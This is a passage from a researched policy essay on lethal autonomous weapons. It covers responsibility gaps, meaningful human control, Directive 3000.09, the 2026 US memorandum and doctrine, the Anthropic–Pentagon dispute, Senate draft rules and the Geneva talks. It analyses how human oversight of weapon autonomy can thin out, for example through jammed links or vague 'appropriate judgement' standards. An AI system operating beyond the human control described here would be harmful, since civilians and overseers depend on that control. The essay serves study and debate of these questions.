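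Thibeau also assumes that accountability will carry over, because a commander who sets a permissive status "owns the consequences". In practice, an officer can be formally responsible for a decision without anyone being held to account for the deaths it causes. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the American investigation found no negligence by the crew.

The commander must also understand the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes how accurate the weapon is compared with a human-operated one, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A busy general may not be able to consider all this, even if official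 procedures require it.

The ICRC sets an even more demanding standard. It treats each attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a legal judgement after that. Before activating it, the user must therefore ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

Some invented figures show why limits on area and time matter so much. Suppose that in each square kilometre of the valley, the drone encounters an average of one civilian truck an hour that looks somewhat like a rocket launcher, and it mistakes one such truck in 200 for a launcher. If it searches 5 square kilometres for 10 minutes, it will encounter 0.83 trucks on average, and the chance of a mistaken attack is about 0.4 percent. If it searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, it will encounter about 200 trucks, and the chance of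 at least one mistaken attack is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

Because the software is the same in both cases, a promise that a machine will act "within bounds" means little until the commander says how wide the bounds are.

### The case for prohibition

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. It would prohibit those whose effects users cannot adequately foresee and those that target people directly. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with limits on area, duration and number of strikes. These rules might allow the drone to search an empty valley for purpose-built launchers, but it would need a reliable way to deactivate itself because nobody could supervise it.

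The ICRC (2026) warns that, because of how autonomous weapons work, their users probably "will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. It considers a weapon that keeps learning after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and has the same concern about swarms that behave in ways nobody planned.

A defender of these weapons could reply that all weapons have uncertain effects. Artillery shells scatter, and gunners know only where each will probably land. But gunners can measure the scatter on a test range and expect something similar in war, whereas a learned system's errors may change with its surroundings, which an enemy can alter. The argument for prohibition is therefore strong against weapons that change after testing or operate in conditions very different from the tests. It is weaker against a fixed program with a long record in similar conditions, even if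 nobody can explain each of its outputs. The ICRC requires that people be able to explain what a weapon does as well as predict it, though a commander who cares mainly about results may not see why an explanation is needed.

The ban on targeting people has a legal reason and a moral one. The legal reason is that a person can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, while an enemy tank normally remains a lawful target. The moral reason, according to the ICRC, is that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the weapon's users and the dignity of the people they attack. This moral objection seems to apply even if the machine makes no mistakes.

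The two reasons support different bans. A machine that destroys a tank also kills the people inside, one of whom may be about to surrender. If it is wrong for a machine to choose to kill a person, it is hard to see why a tank's crew should be an exception. The ICRC's distinction between people and objects makes more sense as a workable legal rule than as a moral boundary.

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the related objection that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers, or even express disrespect. A 2016 reply with the same main title argues that this does not really distinguish autonomous weapons from accepted ones. When a naval mine kills a sailor, for example, no one has considered that sailor in particular either. Sparrow could answer that such mines are wrong too, but his objection would then apply to much more than new technology.

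### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. If nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do, it seems unfair to blame its maker or user. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the worry as having no one to punish, and credits Sparrow with developing it most fully.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime, such as killing soldiers who had surrendered. There are three obvious candidates:

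- The designers built the machine to make its own choices, and may have warned the army about the risks.
- The commander ordered its use but did not choose the killing.
- The machine made the choice, but punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow finds none of them satisfactory. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

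One reply is that the commander is responsible for knowingly taking the risk. A senior officer could even accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A court would then have someone to try, though perhaps the wrong person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting an officer who lacked them would be unfair and difficult.

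Holding the designers responsible is reasonable if they missed a fault that competent engineers would have found, but not if the army ignored their warnings. Responsibility could also lie with the state, which can compensate victims, withdraw the weapon and change its procedures without identifying a guilty individual. These steps may do more to prevent further deaths than a trial would, but they will not satisfy anyone who thinks a war crime requires punishment.

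*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that the case for a responsibility gap is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. There is something odd about a machine that is independent enough to relieve people of blame but not independent enough to bear any. If it only applies rules that people wrote or trained into it, those people should be responsible. But hundreds of people may have contributed to the rules without any of them intending the result.

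The gap also exists with weapons that are not autonomous. People decided to fire at the Tornado, yet the British inquiry found eight contributory factors rather than one culprit. If a just war required a guilty individual for every wrongful death, many ordinary weapons would be ruled out. A more plausible requirement is that someone must answer for the decision to use a weapon and for preventing foreseeable harm. Armies can meet this requirement with autonomous weapons, but they have to assign the responsibility beforehand.

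### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify what people need to remain responsible. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can produce a decision that isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

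The first is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and it must be able to respond correctly if those facts change. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles had a similar weakness, since they relied on a flight path that a friendly jet could also follow.

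The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink.

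The same person must understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know the limits but assume that the commander is responsible for how the weapon is used, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even if everyone acts in good faith. Better training could close the gap, but adding an "approve" button would not.

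On this account, a person does not have to approve every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on an open battlefield, but allow that future weapons might do so in suitable conditions. They also reject Roorda's view that following NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the machine. Changing the surroundings can also help. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under control in a separate lane, and closing Ukraine's airspace to airliners similarly simplifies an automated interceptor's task.

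Meaningful human control does not make an attack lawful. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime may satisfy both of the theory's conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. The theory also leaves open whose reasons are relevant, for example when a commander wants a launcher destroyed quickly but the law requires more care. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the theory so that designers can apply it more easily.

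### Deciding in advance

The advance control directives that Devitt proposes in *Meaningful human command* (2023) are a practical way to create such responsibility. They are modelled on patients' advance care directives. Before signing one, a commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater patrol that lasts for weeks, so people could follow both at a comfortable pace.

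The resulting directive would describe the machine, the conditions it needs, its permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require records for later review. A commander who signed it after receiving incomplete or misleading information would not be fully responsible, just as a patient's consent is doubtful if doctors have withheld important facts.

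The medical comparison also shows the main weakness. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways patients did not expect. War is at least as unpredictable. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. Many combinations will call for the same action, but planners may also overlook a condition completely.

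A directive could tell the machine to do nothing in any situation the directive does not cover, but doing nothing can also be wrong. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel that comes across a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, but they might die if it stays hidden. A commander who had thought only about when to attack would have left no useful instruction for this situation.

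The ICRC also objects on legal grounds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because people must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. Directives therefore seem best suited to narrow tasks in stable surroundings. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. A directive meant to cover two hours over an inhabited valley would be much harder to defend.

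### When waiting costs lives

Supporters of delegation often argue that human approval is too slow. Whether it costs more lives than it saves depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the target is hostile;
- c, the share of mistaken shots that the person would stop;
- M, the average number of deaths from a mistaken shot;
- d, the chance that approval comes too late;
- L, the average number of deaths if a hostile target gets through.

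If the person never rejects a correct shot, approval saves lives on balance when

(1 − p) × c × M > p × d × L.

The figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | p | c | M | d | L | Deaths prevented by approval | Deaths caused by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones attack a city, no airliners flying | 0.999 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.0004 | 1.2 |
| Airliners flying, officer sees only the weapon's screen | 0.98 | 0.2 | 150 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
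| Airliners flying, officer also has air traffic data | 0.98 | 0.8 | 150 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A drone attacks a suspected supply truck | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Human approval does little good when the sky is empty, and when airliners are flying it saves lives only if the officer has information the weapon lacks. Waiting is usually safer with the truck, because little happens if it escapes. But if the truck carried rockets that would kill more than about 0.74 people on average, the delay would cause more deaths than approval prevented.

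The source of the urgency also matters. A defender facing an incoming missile has little choice, but an attacker can often wait or use another weapon. The ICRC argues that an army cannot use the speed of its own weapon as an excuse for failing to protect civilians. If a slower weapon would let a person intervene and is feasible to use, the law may require the army to choose it. Gagnard's argument for constant pressure on the enemy is about military advantage. A faster victory might save lives overall, but that is much harder to establish than the benefit of shooting down a missile.

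### When a local act has wide consequences

The distinction between tactical and strategic decisions helps in assigning work, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a decision can do. Suppose the launchers in the valley can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Destroying one is a tactical act, but the enemy might interpret it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Devitt mentions a less dramatic case, in which uncrewed underwater vehicles stray into another country's waters.

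The ICRC says the law requires commanders deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive to consider indirect effects they can reasonably foresee, however distant in time or place. For example, a strike on a small electrical installation could shut down a hospital's equipment or a city's water pumps.

Software can also turn a minor decision into something like a policy, because whoever sets a rule affects much more than a single engagement. Suppose 500 aircraft use the same targeting rule, each makes 20 decisions a day, and the rule is wrong once in 10,000 decisions. The aircraft will make an average of one mistake a day. Human pilots make mistakes too, but they do not all share exactly the same weakness.

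Whether a decision is tactical still matters morally to some extent, because a commander can usually foresee the effects of a small, brief task better than those of a campaign. But the level of the decision makes no difference to a person the machine might kill. How bad the worst foreseeable outcome is, and whether anyone can reverse it, are better reasons for limiting a machine's authority.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

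Some of these disagreements would disappear with better evidence, while others would not:

| Question | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine mistake civilians for soldiers more often than people do? | Fact | Realistic trials with both |
| Can commanders foresee what it will attack? | Fact | Comparing their predictions with the results |
| Does human approval stop mistaken attacks? | Fact | Exercises with planted errors |
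| How much risk should soldiers accept to protect civilians? | Value | Moral and political argument |
| Is it wrong for a machine to choose to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes? | Value | Moral and political argument |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Both | Better estimates of harm, and a judgement about what justifies it |

If a weapon recognised surrender and distinguished civilians from soldiers more reliably than the best-trained troops, the ICRC's legal argument against targeting people would become much weaker, but its objection about dignity would remain. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths might even think it wrong not to use the weapon. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech given as president of the ICRC, Maurer presents the human role in these decisions as something for people to choose, and they would still have to choose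 it however well the weapon performed in tests.

People also disagree about what to do before the evidence is available. The ICRC argues that prohibitions work best before armies have developed a weapon and come to depend on it, and cites the ban on blinding lasers. An early ban could prevent serious harm, but it could also rule out a weapon that would have spared civilians. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because much of it would come from using the weapons in war.

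## What governments have ordered and agreed

Governments have begun to write rules without waiting for better evidence, and the resulting documents vary widely in legal force. A treaty or statute binds those it covers until states or lawmakers change it. A ministry's directive binds its staff, but the ministry can rewrite it. Doctrine guides how forces fight. Draft laws, negotiating positions and spokespeople's statements bind nobody, although they may show what a government would accept.

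No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to them, as it does to every weapon, and the United States has added rules for its own forces.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can watch and override still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

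The directive also defines how specific the operator's choice must be. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. Ukrainian drones that search an area for any Russian military vehicle would therefore be autonomous weapons under American rules. The same test applies to the Air Force's uncrewed YFQ-44A, which can carry out the steps of a missile launch within "pilot-defined parameters". The weapon is semi-autonomous if the pilot picks out a particular enemy aircraft or flight, but autonomous if the pilot specifies only a type of aircraft.

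Homing missiles can be in either category. A missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the likelihood that its seeker will find only the chosen target. A radar-homing missile would probably qualify if it were fired at a known radar, but would not if it were sent to search a district for any radar.

The directive's central requirement is that these weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when forces use them. It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the belief that the directive requires one as a myth. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons.

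A commander can therefore exercise the required judgement before launch by studying the area, choosing the type of target and deciding how long the weapon may search. The vague wording is useful because a ship's gun and a drone that hunts rocket launchers need different arrangements. But it also makes it hard to show that a given arrangement breaks the rule.

American diplomats have defended this wording at the United Nations. Paul Scharre led the drafting of the directive's first version in 2012. In an annotated copy of the directive published by CNAS (2023), a Washington research organisation, he calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position there. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticises the United States for resisting the word "control" in those talks. The choice of word matters because control suggests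 a continuing ability to influence the weapon, whereas a person can exercise judgement once and then lose contact with it.

The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon whose communications are jammed cannot get that input, so it has to stop. This is a safer default than the one Hepworth and colleagues imagined for a casualty vehicle, which became more autonomous when its radio link failed. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon could operate for ten days over a province and still comply if the commander intended it.

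The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, cyber tools, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes much of what the Air Force calls tactical autonomy, including supply trucks that choose their own routes and programs that disconnect infected computers from a network.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

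At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, stays within limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the second review, testers must assess the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers examine the weapon at both reviews.

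A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An air force that updates its software every night would make many small changes that each fall below that threshold but together could produce a very different weapon. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

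Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

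The second category closely describes the Phalanx gun and probably covers Patriot's automatic mode against missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for design and testing. But the 2003 shootdowns show that a defensive system can kill friendly aircrew even with human supervisors, so the exemption makes more sense as a concession to urgency than as a sign of low risk.

Oddly, defensive weapons exempt from senior review must let an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, while a weapon that goes through the review need not, provided officials are satisfied with the human judgement exercised earlier. The directive does require clear procedures for switching functions off, but these are of little use when the operator has lost contact with the weapon.

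The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but it requires senior approval for all of them. Some other lethal autonomous weapons are exempt from this requirement.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A provision summarised in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require Congress to be told of any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration. The waiver covers only the review, so commanders must still comply with the law of war.

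The Harvard clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Outsiders can say little about how well the reviews work because the Pentagon has released little information about which weapons have gone through them.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version and is probably still in force, although the Pentagon could have changed its policy without publishing the change.

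Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the deadline in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw access to their bases. An enemy that understood this would have reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

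Some analysts want the update to cover more than weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a narrower update of the existing definitions.

A reported error in Iran supports the broader proposal. In September three senior Democratic senators asked for an investigation of public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in the strike at Minab, where a school was hit. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released did not independently establish the failure. If the reports are right, the error arose in software that recommends targets, and the directive's review of autonomous weapons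 may not cover such software.

Written rules also depend on staff to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI.
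- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, so these officials had not necessarily broken a rule. Some projects were also at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, but the vacant posts suggest it will not be fixed quickly.

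### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg later obtained the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future that describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also suggests that fast warfare and enemies' use of AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

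This forecast appears in a guidance document and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine says that in current practice a person initiates the action. It warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a similar assurance. Such statements are useful evidence of what the Pentagon wants the public to believe about present practice, but weak evidence of what it permits, because the directive does not require this and an official can abandon a statement without changing any rule. The word "critical" also leaves room for decisions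 that need no human approval.

The order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Unlike the doctrine, the memorandum is binding on the agencies it addresses. It requires them to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, while ensuring that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". It's unclear when correction must be possible. An officer who watches a drone live and can call off its attack has controllability in a strong sense. One who studies the results afterwards and changes the software before the next flight might also meet the definition, but could not have prevented harm on the first.

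The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the rules may be secret. It requires annual reviews of the directive, which should help the rules keep up with the technology but also gives officials regular chances to loosen them.

### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic, which supplied AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. NDTV reports that Anthropic insisted the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could answer the objection about reliability, but not necessarily the one about human control.

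The Pentagon's directive permits what Anthropic wanted to rule out, so the two sides disagreed about both what the limits should be and who may set them. A company that restricts its model limits the machine from outside the chain of command. The government believes the authority to set limits belongs to elected leaders and the commanders under them. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a supplier who knows a product's faults should not have to provide it for a use the supplier considers unsafe.

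The June memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, supports the government's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

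A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a California court had earlier found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The litigation concerns the government's power over a supplier, and neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs.

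### The Senate committee's draft rules

Congress could give the directive's principles the force of law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely endorsing autonomous weapons while holding people ultimately responsible for the use of force.

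The draft would require that operators be able to supervise the systems it covers. The systems would need a method of intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

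These rules would be stricter than the directive, but how much stricter depends on the final wording and its interpretation. Suppose an operator can cancel a drone's attack while the radio works, but the drone continues alone when an enemy jams the link. The drone has a method of termination, though it doesn't work throughout the mission. A timer that ends the search after ten minutes might also count as a method of termination, even though no person could stop an attack in the ninth minute.

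Records of target selection would help investigators with cases like the Kargu-2 in Libya, where nobody could establish whether a person or a program had chosen the target. A drone that explodes on impact would have to transmit its records beforehand or lose most of them. Records of near misses could be at least as useful, since close calls pointed to faults in the Patriot missile system years before it shot down friendly aircraft.

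The draft would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still influence which targets a president considers.

None of this was law when the committee approved it, because both houses of Congress must first pass the same text and the president must sign it. The Pentagon's operational test office, which would check compliance, faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. Without enough testers, a legal requirement for realistic tests could be met mostly on paper.

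### Project Agincourt

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, the command is meant to build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them across the armed forces. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command.

Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team was also due to tell the services by 4 December which career fields to create for robotics specialists.

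Sources disagree on whether the command needs a new law. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new unified command by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as happened with Space Command in 2019. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the November memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

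The Senate committee's bill contains its own version, a robotics command with somewhat weaker purchasing powers. The National Law Review described this as a Senate-only provision that might not be in the final bill.

The new command's approved mission is to produce large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and adapt them quickly. The command would not change how much a machine may decide, but it could affect delegation indirectly. A force with thousands more machines will need either many more operators or more autonomy, and a command whose success depends on fielding machines quickly has a reason to see reviews as obstacles. Hegseth could counter this by also judging the command on accidents and compliance with the directive.

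### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. In December 2021 Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations on a binding agreement. The United States had instead suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support.

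In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, although Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that they left its legal nature undecided. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the convention's November conference to use these elements as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

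Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed binding negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). But some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed on "develop" instead. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

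The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

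The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It also noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN committee resolution the month before. Those states are a large majority of the world's countries, but such a resolution does not oblige anyone to act, and a majority cannot overrule objectors in a body that works by consensus.

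The two-year mandate is better than the one from 2021, which provided only ten days of discussion in 2022. It still restricts no weapons, and a future protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. That treaty could have stronger rules, but the countries building the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

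### Russia, China and an unwritten understanding

Russia has argued in its papers for the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. Russia accepts that people should keep control of these weapons, but wants each state to decide how, and does not consider direct control the only option. This position would let Russia describe almost any arrangement as human control.

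China supports a ban in principle, but on a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that go beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want, because adding an off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon. Human Rights Watch's 2021 list of countries in favour of new law also records China as wanting to ban only the use of such weapons, which would leave China free to develop them.

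The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's own account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), uses the broader phrase "always under human control" for AI. Such an understanding may help the two countries talk during a crisis. However, "involved" could describe a person who approves each shot or one who wrote the targeting rules a year earlier, and neither country has offered a way to check compliance.

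### Approve, stop or set limits

These texts and positions give different answers to the question of what a person must be able to do when a machine attacks.

| Text or position | Legal force | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binds the US Defense Department | Set limits of time and area, and in exempt lethal defensive weapons also be able to stop an engagement |
| US targeting doctrine, on future systems | Guidance | Monitor actions that AI initiates |
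| June 2026 memorandum | Binds US national security agencies | Monitor, and correct "as needed" |
| Senate committee's draft | None unless enacted | Supervise, with a method to intervene or terminate |
| Anthropic's position | None on the government | Make the final decision to use force |
| Red Cross proposal | None | Set narrow limits, and never let the weapon target people |
| China's 2022 paper | None | Be able to stop the weapon |
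| Russia's position | None | Whatever each state decides |
| Geneva mandate | Commits states to further work | Not yet decided |

Current American rules do not require a person to approve every attack. The assurances that come closest to such a requirement, from Pentagon officials and Bessent, are spoken or informal and vague about what the person has to do.

These differences would determine whether a commander could send the armed drone over the valley to hunt rocket launchers while an enemy jams its radio link. Under the directive, the drone is an autonomous weapon with no exemption, but senior officials could approve it if they were satisfied with its design, tests and limits. The Senate draft might prohibit the mission, or it might allow an automatic cut-off as a method of termination. Under China's paper, the drone would probably be acceptable if someone could stop it, but the paper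 does not make clear whether losing the radio link makes it unstoppable. Anthropic's condition would rule out the mission unless a person could make the final decision on each attack.
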